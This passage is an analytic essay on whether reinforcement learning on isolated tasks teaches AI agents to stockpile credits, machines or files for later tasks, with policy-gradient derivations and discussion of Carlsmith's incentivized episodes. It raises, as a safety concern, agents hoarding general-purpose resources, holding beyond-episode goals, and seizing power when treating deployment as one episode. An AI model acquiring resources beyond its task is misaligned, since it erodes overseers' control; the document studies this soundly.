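# Whether training on single tasks can teach an AI agent to save resources for later tasks

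## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a language model that works through a job in steps. At each step it runs a command or calls some other tool, then reads the result, until the job is done. Developers train most agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many tasks, each attempt earns a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the actions behind high scores more likely. Usually nothing carries over from one practice task to the next. For example, an agent might repair a bug in one codebase, then start on a clean machine with a different bug. Real users send one request after another, often about the same project and on the same account, so something saved from Monday's job could be useful on Thursday. It is not obvious whether an agent trained only on isolated tasks would learn to save it.

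Suppose a user asks a coding agent why a nightly data export keeps failing. The agent has 100 prepaid credits for calling outside services, and 60 are left after it finds and repairs the fault. It could stop there. It could also put the diagnostic script it wrote in a shared folder, which would save somebody an hour if a similar export broke next month. Or it could reserve a second machine, because machines are scarce and a later job might need one. Neither sharing the script nor reserving the machine would help the user who asked about the export.

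Agents routinely finish tasks with part of their budget left over. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that shows Claude models a running countdown of the tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) they may still use on a job. In its worked example, a security audit with a budget of 100,000 tokens uses 19,000 and finishes with about 81,000 unused. The user's next message starts a fresh budget, so those tokens can't be used later.

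### Stockpiling and its lookalikes

A request is a task that a user gives an agent. Stockpiling is gathering or keeping more than the present request needs because later requests may need it. The saved script and the spare machine fit this definition. The 60 unspent credits may not, since credits can go unspent for other reasons.

Frugality means using little of a resource because each use carries an immediate penalty, whatever the future holds. If every call costs money or causes delay, a frugal agent will make fewer calls, and it would make just as few if it couldn't carry any leftover budget forward. Economists call the extra future reward from one more leftover unit of a resource its shadow price. Stockpiling is worthwhile only when the shadow price is above zero, while frugality doesn't depend on it.

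An agent is also not stockpiling when it acquires something large that the present job requires. For example, if the export fails only when two machines write at once, the agent needs a second machine to reproduce the fault.

Insurance within a task is easier to mistake for stockpiling, because it involves a reserve. OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) gives an example in which ordinary software (the controller), rather than the agent, holds a reserve for a single support ticket. The ticket has a budget of $0.02, and any call to the model could cost as much as $0.0146. The controller sets that maximum aside before each call, only for use on the same ticket, and afterwards returns whatever the call did not use. The first reply costs $0.01, and the controller then stops because the remaining $0.01 might not cover another call.

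We can distinguish these behaviours by imagining that the agent knows for certain that no further request will ever come. A frugal agent would still leave credits unspent, and an agent that insures itself would still hold some back until its tests passed. An agent that was stockpiling would no longer have a reason to save the script. An agent that writes reusable scripts only because the programmers in its training text did so is harder to classify, because it might still save the script. This looks like stockpiling from outside and has some of the same effects, but the agent need not be responding to the prospect of later work.

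### What outlasts a request

An agent can save a resource for later tasks only if that resource carries over, and many don't. A model's context, the text available to it while it works, lasts only for the session. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, each session of its hosted agents starts with a fresh context by default, and any state the agent built up is lost when the session ends. Unused tokens don't carry over either.

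Notes and files can outlast a session if someone provides storage for them. Anthropic's agents can have a memory store, a directory of text documents that the agent reads and edits with its ordinary file tools and that later sessions can open. A store holds at most 10,000 memories, so space for notes is also a resource an agent could run short of.

Whether saved credits help with a later task depends on whose budget they belong to. Docker, which makes container software, counts an agent's spending across all the messages in a session and gives each new session a fresh budget. An agent that spends less on one message therefore has more left for later messages in the same session. Anthropic lets organisations set spending limits for each chat channel, which work as team budgets, so credits left over from one person's request are available for a colleague's.

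Machines, logins and permissions tend to last until somebody withdraws them, even if nobody meant to keep them. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service Amazon built to supply sandboxes, the isolated computers in which agents train. In one stress test, callers gave up on their requests while the machines were still starting, the cleanup stopped too, and 5,904 sandboxes remained until the whole job shut down. The episode shows that compute can stay claimed after the request for it has ended, even when no agent is hoarding it.

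*Artificial Id* (2026) distinguishes long-horizon work, in which an agent may spend days on one objective and then terminate, from persistent operation, in which state survives the end of one task and influences the next. Stockpiling requires persistent operation, however long each task takes. If the operator wipes the machine after a week-long job, the agent can't use anything it saved there in its next task.

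### How an agent learns from tasks

Yan and colleagues describe a typical training loop for coding agents. Each task comes with a bug report or similar issue, a copy of the code at a fixed point in its history, an image of the machine to run it on, and a set of tests. The agent runs commands and edits files in a sandbox over many turns. One complete attempt is called a rollout. When the agent stops, the trainer extracts a patch, the list of changes to the code, and applies it to a clean copy in a separate sandbox. It runs the tests there to determine the reward, and a patch that fails them scores zero. The trainer then releases both sandboxes and passes the reward to the learning algorithm. Amazon used 3.1 million sandboxes this way in two weeks, for 122 training runs.

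An episode is the unit of training that starts from some state, ends, and receives a score, so here it is one rollout. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the textbook definition of the return, which is the total reward that counts toward an action taken at step $t$ of an episode that ends at step $T$:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{k-t} \, r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, and the sum runs over rewards from the action's own step onward. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, and the agent is "myopic". The sum stops at $T$, and Murphy sets the return to zero from there on.

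Language-model agents are often trained with an even simpler reward scheme. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the agent receives its only reward when the interaction ends. Without discounting, every action in the rollout therefore has the same return, which is the final score.

Wolfe, in *Agentic RL*, describes training as an alternation between collecting rollouts and updating the policy, the rule by which the model picks its actions. In the basic policy gradient method the update is

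$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_t G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability it gives to action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. In words: shift the model so that each action it took becomes more probable, in proportion to the return that followed. Amazon's runs use a variant, GRPO, that compares several attempts at the same task. If three of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 3/8. Each passing attempt stands 5/8 above that and its actions become more likely, while each failing attempt stands 3/8 below and its actions become less likely. The comparison is between whole attempts. A useless detour in a successful attempt gets the same encouragement as the line of code that fixed the bug, at least until enough other attempts average it out.

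The environment is reset before the next episode. *ME-VLM* (2026), which trains agents for robotics and other tasks, starts each rollout from a reproducible snapshot and afterwards discards or resets the environment, so that side effects can't leak into other rollouts. Wolfe gives the practical reason that several attempts at one task run side by side, and an error in one would otherwise spoil the rest. But Yan and colleagues note that the usual commands for restoring a code repository do not restore the whole environment, so before they reuse a grading machine, they also check its installed packages, home directories and running processes against a recorded baseline. Where a reset is missing or incomplete, the environment is persistent to the extent that what one episode leaves behind is still there when the next begins.

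### Two meanings of "episode"

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk, distinguishes an intuitive episode from an incentivized one. The intuitive episode is whatever natural-looking unit the developers choose to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a chat with one user. The incentivized episode is the period after an action during which the action's consequences can affect the training update. This period depends on how the training works, so developers may have to examine the training closely to determine it.

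Suppose developers give an agent ten support tickets in a row on one machine, score each ticket, and call each one an episode. If the training rule credits an action only with the score of its own ticket, the intuitive episode and the incentivized episode are probably both one ticket. But if the rule credits an action with all the scores from that point onward, the agent gets more credit for saving a script during the second ticket when it needs that script to solve the seventh. The incentivized episode then runs to the end of the batch, although the intuitive episode is still one ticket.

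*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, similarly defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current one. An episode in this sense can also be only part of a continuous transcript. If an agent writes code and then earns a separate reward for finding mistakes in it, the review is its own episode.

Training could teach an agent to save even if the incentivized episode is very short. For example, a human reviewer might give marks for code that looks reusable. Carlsmith does not count the later reuse as part of the incentivized episode, because the update depends on the reviewer's prediction and not on the reuse itself.

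### Incentives that a learner can miss

Saving resources might raise an agent's scores even if training never teaches the agent to save. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines three terms that help describe this. An incentive for a behavior is *present* if the behavior would increase performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to perform the behavior more often than chance. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it performs the behavior.

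Their example is a news recommender whose score depends on predicting what readers will click. Some readers are easier to predict than others, so the recommender has an incentive to drive the difficult ones away. An algorithm trained without information about how its choices change the readership won't learn to do this, and the incentive stays hidden. Developers can reveal it by adding an outer loop, a further round of selection among trained models, that takes those effects into account. Even then, the recommender may not drive readers away, perhaps because working out which articles repel which readers is too hard.

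For the coding agent, the incentive to save the script is present if the script would improve results on later tasks. It is revealed only if those improvements, or something correlated with them, can affect the update. If an agent saves nothing, the incentive may be hidden, or the agent may not have learned to pursue it. To help separate these explanations, Krueger and colleagues built environments simple enough that a learner could be expected to pursue any incentive revealed to it. They found that the choice of training algorithm alone can determine whether the incentive is hidden or revealed. They also note that hiding an incentive does not prohibit the behavior, which may still occur incidentally.

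### Three questions about training

With these terms in hand, the question about saving comes apart into three.

Training pushes an agent to save resources for later tasks if the benefit to those tasks falls inside the incentivized episode and so raises the return on the action that saved the resources.

Training can discourage an agent from saving resources, because saving takes effort and extra effort can reduce reward. Murphy calculates that with a discount factor of 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. An agent that uses the two extra steps to save a script for later therefore receives less reward for the current task. If developers don't penalize extra steps, this pressure may not exist.

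An agent might save resources even if nothing in its training encourages saving. It could have picked up the habit from human writing before reinforcement learning began, since people save things all the time. It could also come out of training with a beyond-episode goal, which is a goal about outcomes that happen too late to affect any training update.

The answers matter to people who simply want agents to be good at their jobs. As Anthropic puts it, a model learning from experience must decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. Remembering the right things may help a lot. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that at Harvey, which uses Claude agents for legal drafting, completion rates in tests rose about sixfold with a feature that lets agents keep lessons between sessions, including workarounds for particular file types. This is a customer's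 result in a product announcement that gives no baseline, so the exact multiple deserves little weight. If training on isolated tasks gives agents no reason to keep such lessons, developers will have to provide that reason in another way.

The safety worry is that an agent might also keep spare credits, machines and logins, which are useful for almost anything, including things that no user asked for. The risk also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Redwood Research argues that an AI seeking reward on its current episode is unlikely to seize power from humans if the episode ends after one small piece of work, since it has too little time. The danger grows if the AI treats its whole deployment as a single long episode. Developers may not be able to tell from good behavior in training which sort of agent they have. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that near-identical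 behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motivation behind it. For example, two agents might both leave a tidy script in the shared folder, but only one of them might go on to reserve the machine.

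## What the training signal rewards when each task is isolated

Tasks are isolated when every episode starts from a situation drawn at random from the same fixed collection, regardless of what the agent did in earlier episodes. A full reset after each task ensures this. We can then calculate how strongly the basic policy gradient encourages an agent to save resources for later tasks.

### The average push toward saving

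Let $p_0(s_0)$ be the probability that an episode starts in situation $s_0$, and let $P$ describe how the environment responds to each action. A complete attempt $\tau$ then has probability

$$p_\theta(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the average total reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$. Murphy derives the direction of steepest improvement from the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, which gives

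$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum. Neither $p_0$ nor $P$ contains $\theta$, so their terms vanish and only the agent's own choices remain. Rewards that arrived before an action also drop out, because they contribute zero on average, as OpenAI's *Extra Material* proves. What is left is the update rule from the previous section, averaged over attempts:

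$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Saving could have mattered through the start distribution $p_0$. If the resources the agent left unspent changed how later episodes began, $p_0$ would depend on $\theta$ and have its own gradient. Resetting the environment between episodes removes that dependence.

Now take a single decision. The coding agent has repaired the export and can either copy its diagnostic script to the shared folder or stop. Let $q$ be the probability that it copies, and write $q = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so that $z$ is a number training can move up or down. If $Q_{\text{copy}}$ and $Q_{\text{stop}}$ are the average returns after each choice, the average push on $z$ is proportional to

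$$q(1-q)\,(Q_{\text{copy}} - Q_{\text{stop}})$$

The trainer grades the patch in a different sandbox and then discards both machines, so the script can't affect the score. Attempts with the script and attempts without it therefore have the same average score, and training doesn't make the agent more or less likely to write one.

Copying the script during a successful attempt gets the same credit as everything else in that attempt, but stopping also gets that credit in successful attempts where the agent simply stopped, and on average the two effects cancel. Subtracting a baseline, such as the typical score on the task, doesn't change this, because Murphy shows that a baseline adds nothing to the updates on average and only makes them less noisy.

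### Charges for steps and tokens

If copying lowers the reward at all, the push becomes negative. Suppose copying takes 500 tokens and the developers subtract 0.01 from the reward for every thousand tokens. Then $Q_{\text{copy}}$ is 0.005 below $Q_{\text{stop}}$, and the push is proportional to $-0.005\,q(1-q)$. Discounting also makes the push negative. With a discount factor of 0.99, succeeding after 17 steps rather than 15 lowers the discounted reward by about 0.017.

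A cap on length makes extra work risky. According to the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a response that hits the cap typically scores zero because its final answer is missing, even if it was on course to be correct. In one run, a cap of about 8,000 tokens initially cut off roughly 40% of responses. An agent working near such a cap could lose its whole reward by stopping to save a script. The report also found that training the model to make the actions in cut-off responses less likely led it to use tokens more efficiently. Some training recipes directly shape the reward for overlong responses, as *OR Else* (2026) describes.

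Some details of these algorithms don't favor brevity. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, divides each attempt's contribution to the update by its length in tokens, so the update penalizes each token of a failed 2,000-token attempt half as much as each token of a failed 1,000-token attempt. *OR Else* mentions a bias in GRPO that can favor longer responses, and a corrected version that uses fewer tokens. Such a bias might reduce the penalty for a detour that saves a script, but it would do the same for a pointless detour of equal length.

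### The shadow price of a leftover credit

The script could not help the present task once the agent had finished with it, but spending more credits often can. Suppose the agent has 12 credits and earns a reward of $10\sqrt{x}$ for spending $x$ of them on a task, so each additional credit adds less reward than the one before.

If the episode contains one task, the agent earns the most, 34.6, by spending all 12 credits. Spending only 6 earns 24.5. If GRPO compares one attempt of each kind, the attempt that spends 6 falls below their average of 29.6, so the update discourages holding back 6 credits.

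If one episode contains two of these tasks and their rewards are added together, spending everything on the first still earns 34.6 but leaves nothing for the second, while spending 6 on each earns 49.0.

To see what has changed, let $V(b)$ be the most reward the agent can still earn with $b$ leftover credits. It should keep spending on the present task until the next credit would earn just as much later:

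$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{x}} = V'(b), \qquad b = 12 - x$$

The left side is the extra reward per credit spent now, and the right side is the shadow price. With one more task to come, $V(b) = 10\sqrt{b}$, and both sides equal 2.04 when each task gets 6 credits. With no more tasks, $V(b)$ is zero however many credits are left, so the shadow price is also zero. The twelfth credit still adds about 1.5 to the present task's reward, so the agent spends it.

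| Tasks counted together | Credits spent on the first | Shadow price of a leftover credit | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 34.6 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.04 | 49.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.50 | 60.0 |
| 12 | 1 | 5.00 | 120.0 |

Training on single tasks always puts the agent in the first row, even if its users will later put it in the last.

Planning methods for businesses can carry a price on a resource from one episode to the next. *Online Resource Allocation in Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (Lee, Overman and Lee, 2023) studies a decision-maker with one budget for all its episodes, much like a hotel answering booking requests as its rooms fill up. The paper's dual method keeps a running price on the resource and uses it to weigh each episode's reward against what the episode consumes. In isolated training, each episode has its own budget, so there is no effect on later episodes for such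 a price to measure.

### Leftovers that have nothing to do with later tasks

A developer can make an agent leave credits unspent, without giving it any later task, by penalizing spending. Suppose the training signal now deducts 2.5 for each credit spent, so the reward for a single task is $10\sqrt{x} - 2.5x$. The agent does best by spending 4 credits and leaving 8. It is being frugal, but the shadow price of credits is still zero because an extra credit would not increase its reward.

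The three-task agent in the table also spends 4 credits on its first task, so someone who watched only that task couldn't tell the two agents apart. They differ when the number of later tasks changes. An agent that plans ahead would spend 1 credit on the first of 12 tasks, but all 12 credits if it knew no more tasks were coming. An agent that had learned only the single-task optimum would spend 4 in both cases, because later tasks never affected its score.

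An agent can also finish with a large remainder because it took extra compute in case the task needed it. Suppose a task needs 4 units of compute with probability 0.8 and 10 units with probability 0.2. Success earns a reward of 1, each unit taken subtracts 0.02, and the agent must take all its compute at the start, before it knows which amount it needs. Taking 10 units guarantees success and yields $1 - 0.20 = 0.80$. Taking 4 yields $0.80 - 0.08 = 0.72$ on average. Training therefore favors taking 10, and in four cases out of five the agent finishes with 6 units unused.

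If the agent bought new units for every request and nobody reclaimed the leftovers, ten requests would leave about 48 spare units on average. The agent would have bought each unit for the task at hand, but an auditor who looked only at the account might well call this stockpiling.

Changing when the agent can buy compute, or how many tasks are hard, would help the auditor find out whether it is saving for later requests. If an agent that only maximizes reward on the current task could buy the extra 6 units halfway through, it would start with 4, buy more only for hard tasks, and earn about 0.90 on average with nothing left over. If it had to buy them at the start, it would stop doing so when hard tasks made up less than 12% of the total, because the extra units cost 0.12 and would add less than that to the chance of success. An agent that was gathering compute for later requests would have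 a reason to keep buying in both cases.

### When a time limit gives leftovers a value

Besides the rewards that actually arrive, many training methods use a critic, which is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a given state. One method Murphy describes uses the current step's reward plus the critic's estimate for the next state in its update, but sets that estimate to zero if the episode has ended. Whether leftover resources count can therefore depend on whether the software records the last state as a real ending or as an interruption.

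Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons for stopping the clock. Sometimes the limit is part of the task, as when an agent must travel as far as it can in a fixed time. At other times the task has no natural end, and developers cut it into short pieces only to give the agent more varied practice. For the second kind, they recommend adding the critic's estimate at the cut-off:

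$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[G_{t:T} + \gamma^{T-t}\,v(S_T) \mid S_t = s\big]$$

Here $G_{t:T}$ is the reward up to the cut-off at step $T$, and $S_T$ is the state the agent has reached by then, including any leftover resources. If the critic has learned that more reward tends to follow when the agent holds more credits, training rewards the agent for keeping them, even if the trainer then resets the environment before anyone can spend them.

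The effect could be large. Suppose some episodes of the credit task start with 6 credits, and the critic learns from them that 6 credits at the start of a task are worth 24.5. Suppose also that the trainer cuts off every episode after one task and adds the critic's estimate without discounting. Spending 6 of 12 credits would then count as 49.0 (24.5 from the task plus the critic's 24.5), while spending all 12 would count as 34.6. The agent would learn to save half its credits for a second task, even though no episode includes one.

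If the critic also learns from these enlarged totals, its estimates build on one another. With a discount of 0.9 per task, the calculation converges on spending about 2.3 credits and keeping 9.7. The agent would actually earn 15.1 per episode, less than half of the 34.6 it could have earned.

Pardo and colleagues' experiments with a simulated one-legged robot show both kinds of behavior. The robot earns reward for moving forward and can trade balance for distance, so balance works like a resource. When training treated a limit of 300 steps as the real end and the robot could see the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. It would have fallen if the simulation had continued. When training instead added the critic's estimate of future reward at each cut-off, the robot learned to stay upright and could hop for at least a million steps, even though its training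 episodes lasted only 200.

This is good evidence that short, separate episodes can teach an agent to preserve something that is useful after an episode ends. But the robot's later steps were part of the same task, and the critic could learn the value of staying balanced from the middle of other episodes. A critic could estimate the value of leftover credits for a different task only if it had been trained on data in which rewards depended on those credits.

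Agents that can't see how much time remains may also hold back. In another of their examples, an agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a reward of -1 at every later step. The best plan is to jump on the last step, but an agent without a clock can't learn it. In any episode longer than one step, that agent's best policy is to stay put. This happens even without a critic, because the agent is avoiding losses at further steps in the same episode.

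A critic that isn't given the remaining time can also assign value to goals the agent no longer has time to reach. Pardo and colleagues observed this in a small grid game, where the agent set off for the nearest goal even when it couldn't arrive before time ran out. They note that REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, avoids this problem because it uses complete returns.

Published descriptions of a training run may omit how it handled cut-offs. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) listed the handling of episode endings among the design choices that developers often overlook or don't document. It also confirmed that adding the critic's estimate considerably improves simulated walking.

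Language models offer a closer case. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), from ByteDance, updates the model before its responses are complete. In the experiments, a response could run to 24,000 tokens, but the trainer paused it every 8,000 and used a critic to estimate how well it was going. The response then continued in the next round. The critic's estimate stood in for the rest of the same response, and the critic learned only from the real scores of finished responses. The calculation included nothing that might happen after the final answer. For training to reward saving resources for later tasks, developers would have to treat the boundary between tasks as an interruption too.

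GRPO has no critic. *DeepSeekMath* dropped it because a critic is typically another model comparable in size to the one being trained, which takes a lot of memory and computation. In its simplest form, GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token in the attempt. If the trainer cuts an attempt off, that attempt gets whatever score the grader assigns, usually zero. Credits left in the account don't affect the score unless the grader counts them.

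### Noise and shared parameters

A push that is zero on average is rarely zero in a particular update. In the earlier group of eight attempts, three passed. If the agent happened to copy its script in two of the passing attempts and one of the failing ones, the distances of those three scores from the average add up to a net push toward copying of $2 \times 5/8 - 3/8 = 7/8$. The update then makes copying more likely, even though copying did not affect the score. Stanford's *Policy Gradients* notes that the same reward may go to "many unrelated earlier actions".

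The next group may push $q$ the other way, but these random steps may not cancel out within one training run. The steps also shrink as $q$ approaches 0 or 1, so the agent can drift into copying nearly always or nearly never and stay there for a long time. Two runs that differ only in random seed could end with opposite habits.

Noise can also hide small reductions in reward. With a token charge of 0.005 and a pass rate of 3/8, an agent that copies its script half the time would need roughly 37,000 attempts before the charge was as large as the typical chance difference in average reward between attempts with and without copying. Amazon's training runs averaged about 25,000 sandboxes, so a charge that small might have little noticeable effect in one run. The 0.017 reduction from discounting would reach the same threshold after about 3,200 attempts.

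Shared parameters produce more consistent effects. A language model has no separate dial for each habit, so an update that encourages action $a$ in situation $s$ also changes the probability of copying a script in some other situation $s'$:

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(\text{copy} \mid s') \approx \eta\,G\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{copy} \mid s')$$

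Here $\eta$ is the size of the training step. The dot product measures how far the two choices depend on the same parameters in the same way. If it is positive, rewarding one encourages the other. For example, an agent rewarded for keeping its test files until the end of a long repair might also keep files after the repair. Pressure to be brief could equally discourage saving where using tokens carries no penalty. Wang and Xu (2026) conjecture in *AllocBench* that common post-training methods suppress models' ability to hold back a limited budget for building tools.

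The derivation above shows that the file's later usefulness contributes to none of these spillovers, because a reset prevents it from affecting any score. The derivation doesn't predict which spillover will dominate.

### Whether the result is true by definition

Carlsmith describes the incentivized episode as a period beyond which we know "by definition" that training doesn't directly pressure a model to care about consequences. A commenter on Carlsmith's text objects that we can't know this from a definition. The commenter argues that we may know which events supply the incentive without knowing which behavior or goals they encourage, and would prefer the name "incentivizing episode".

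The argument rests on an extreme case in which developers want a model to care about what happens after some time $t$. They reward behavior that suggests such concern, or use interpretability tools to find signs of it inside the model and reward those. All the rewards arrive before $t$, but the training still seems to put direct pressure on the model to care about later events, because the developers designed it to do that. Less deliberate versions could be harder to notice. Training can favor a goal that extends beyond the episode as long as models that score well within the episode are more likely to have that goal.

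On this view, it matters how reliably two things go together, not how directly training acts on one of them. For example, someone who keeps a number small also keeps its square small, whichever of the two they meant to control. The commenter acknowledges that the practical difference may be modest, perhaps only that such goals should be expected to be rare instead of called impossible.

Carlsmith had already granted part of this. A model rewarded for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes might learn the goal of maximizing its coins over all time. That goal could earn more reward than one limited to the ten minutes, perhaps because it is simpler and leaves more capacity for finding coins. Carlsmith accepts that it would then be natural to say there is direct pressure toward the longer-term goal, but still classes the goal as beyond-episode because nothing after the ten minutes affects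 the update.

Suppose the grader in the credit example expects more work to come and adds a bonus of 2.04 for each unspent credit. The reward for a single task becomes $10\sqrt{x} + 2.04(12 - x)$, which is highest when the agent spends about 6 credits. It saves the other 6, just as it would if a second task counted. Training therefore encourages the agent to save even though every episode is isolated, so the commenter is right that the definition alone can't rule this out.

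But suppose the operator deletes all leftover credits after each episode. The grader still adds the bonus to the score, so every update stays the same and the agent keeps saving credits that can no longer be used in later tasks. The derivation supports the narrower claim that changing what happens after an episode doesn't change the update if the scores stay the same.

The commenter also argues that an update affects what happens outside the episode as directly as what happens inside it. That is true of the model's later behavior, which each update changes. Carlsmith's claim is compatible with this because it concerns how an action's consequences affect the update.

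The objection gives no general reason to expect stockpiling, because a reward can favor saving or spending. In the plain credit task, the reward favors spending everything. With the script, it favors neither choice, and with a charge of 2.5 per credit, it favors leaving 8 unspent. According to the comment, Carlsmith's most salient reason for not expecting beyond-episode goals to arise naturally is that training puts no direct pressure on a model to develop them. Judging whether that reason holds for a particular training run requires examining what its graders, charges and critics actually reward.

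## What changes when the environment carries state between episodes

If the trainer stops resetting the coding agent's shared folder and credit account, whatever the agent leaves there in one episode remains for the next, so saving can raise later scores. But training may still not teach the agent to save, because the usual update never connects those later scores to the earlier saving.

### The two parts of the derivative

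Let $d_\theta(s)$ be the share of episodes that start in situation $s$ if the agent keeps the same policy for a long time, and let $V_\theta(s)$ be its average return in an episode that starts there. Its long-run reward per episode is then

$$J(\theta) = \sum_s d_\theta(s)\,V_\theta(s)$$

A change in $\theta$ affects both factors, so the derivative has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_s d_\theta(s)\,\nabla_\theta V_\theta(s) \;+\; \sum_s V_\theta(s)\,\nabla_\theta d_\theta(s)$$

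The first sum is the effect on the reward the agent earns from its current starting situations, and the second is the effect on how often each starting situation occurs. If copying the diagnostic script takes effort, the resulting loss of reward appears in the first sum, and the script's benefit to later episodes appears in the second.

Ordinary per-episode policy gradients estimate only the first sum. They treat the distribution of starting situations as fixed and credit each action only with reward up to the end of its own episode. With a full reset, leaving out the second sum causes no error, because $d_\theta$ doesn't depend on $\theta$ and the sum is zero. In a persistent environment, the update can point in the wrong direction if the second sum has the opposite sign from the first and a larger magnitude.

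*Score-Aware Policy-Gradient and Performance Guarantees using Local Lyapunov Stability* (Comte, Jonckheere and colleagues, 2023) derives a step-by-step version for systems such as queues and server networks. Restarting these systems is often impractical, so each round of learning begins in the state where the last one stopped. The derivative also has one term for the agent's choices and another for the distribution of states. The second term is hard to compute directly because it depends on how the environment responds to the policy, which the learner usually doesn't know. A standard way around this is to credit each action with an estimate of all the reward that follows, but per-episode training leaves out any reward that comes after the episode ends.

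The same problem can occur within an episode. *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) examines a common simplification that drops a discount weight from the policy gradient. The resulting update captures how a policy change affects the value of states, but it doesn't properly account for how the change affects which states the agent visits.

Outside reinforcement learning, researchers use the term performative prediction for problems where a deployed model changes the data it later receives. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues, 2026) splits the gradient in the same way and illustrates it with a seller choosing prices. To put numbers on this, suppose the seller makes 4 on each item and sells 100 a day, and that each extra 1 of margin loses 30 sales. If the seller treats sales as fixed, each extra 1 of margin appears to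 add 100 a day. But the lost sales cost $4 \times 30 = 120$, so the true slope is $-20$ and the seller should lower the price. Simple retraining methods leave out the second term, which here is the cost of lost sales, and *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021) reports that existing methods for this setting generally settle on a suboptimal solution.

### A test in which saving pays

Krueger and colleagues built a small test for reinforcement learning in which the two parts pull in opposite directions. It adapts the prisoner's dilemma so that the agent plays each round against its own previous move. Their moves are "cooperate" and "defect", which we can read as saving and spending. Each round is its own episode as far as the learner is concerned, and the agent can't see what it did last time. The rewards are:

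| | Spends now | Saves now |
|---|---|---|
| Spent last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Saved last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Saving always costs 1/2 now and always adds 1 to the next reward. If the agent saves with a fixed probability $q$, it also saved last time with probability $q$, so its average reward is

$$q - \frac{q}{2} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{q}{2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

An agent that always saves averages 0, and one that always spends averages $-1/2$. The slope with respect to $q$ is $+1/2$, the sum of $-1/2$ from the present episode and $+1$ from better starts to later episodes. The per-episode update includes only the $-1/2$, so it trains the agent to spend.

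Retraining after the environment has adjusted doesn't help. Once the agent always spends, every episode starts in the poor state, where spending is still better by 1/2. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this kind of outcome more generally. Earlier methods for environments that respond to the deployed policy retrain repeatedly, treating the current environment as fixed each time. They are designed to reach a stable policy, meaning one that further retraining would leave unchanged, but such a policy is suboptimal.

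### Whether lucky starts reinforce saving

Carlsmith discusses a similar case in which an agent can take a reward of 1 for itself each day or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. Researchers Carlsmith consulted thought some training algorithms would favor taking the 1, but Carlsmith said in a footnote that he was still unsure. If the agent doesn't know whether the previous day's agent gave it the 10, receiving it brings much more reward than expected. The update might then reinforce whatever policy tends to lead to the agent receiving the 10.

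We can check this by following the updates. Suppose half of all days start well and the agent gives half the time, so its average reward is 5.5. Giving earns 10 after a good start and 0 after a bad one, which is 4.5 above average or 5.5 below, for a mean of $-0.5$. Taking earns 11 or 1, which is 5.5 above average or 4.5 below, for a mean of $+0.5$. After a good start, the updates reinforce giving, but they reinforce taking more.

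The result doesn't depend on these numbers. Let $b(s)$ be the extra reward that comes from starting in situation $s$, whatever the agent then does. Its average contribution to the update is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0$$

because the probabilities of the possible actions always add up to 1. The generous act that produced the good start belonged to an earlier episode, whose own update didn't include the benefit. This remains true if the agent can see how the day started, and it remains true while the policy is changing, since the start is already settled when the agent chooses.

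So Carlsmith's worry doesn't hold on average for the basic policy gradient, but luck makes the updates noisier. A difference of 10 between good and bad starts can easily hide a difference of 1 between the two actions, so an agent could drift toward giving for a while by chance.

The argument also requires each update to use fresh episodes from the current policy. Suppose a trainer instead pools episodes from many versions of a model and trains the next version to imitate the best ones. In Krueger and colleagues' test, versions that always save would score 0 and versions that always spend would score $-1/2$. The best episodes would therefore come mostly from versions that save, and good starts would be correlated with saving.

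### Which algorithms learned to save

Krueger and colleagues first ran their test with REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, and a discount factor of zero. The policy had a single adjustable number, which set the probability of spending. They started agents from random values of this number and used learning rates from 0.01 to 1. The agents learned to spend, as the derivative predicts, and hardly ever learned to save.

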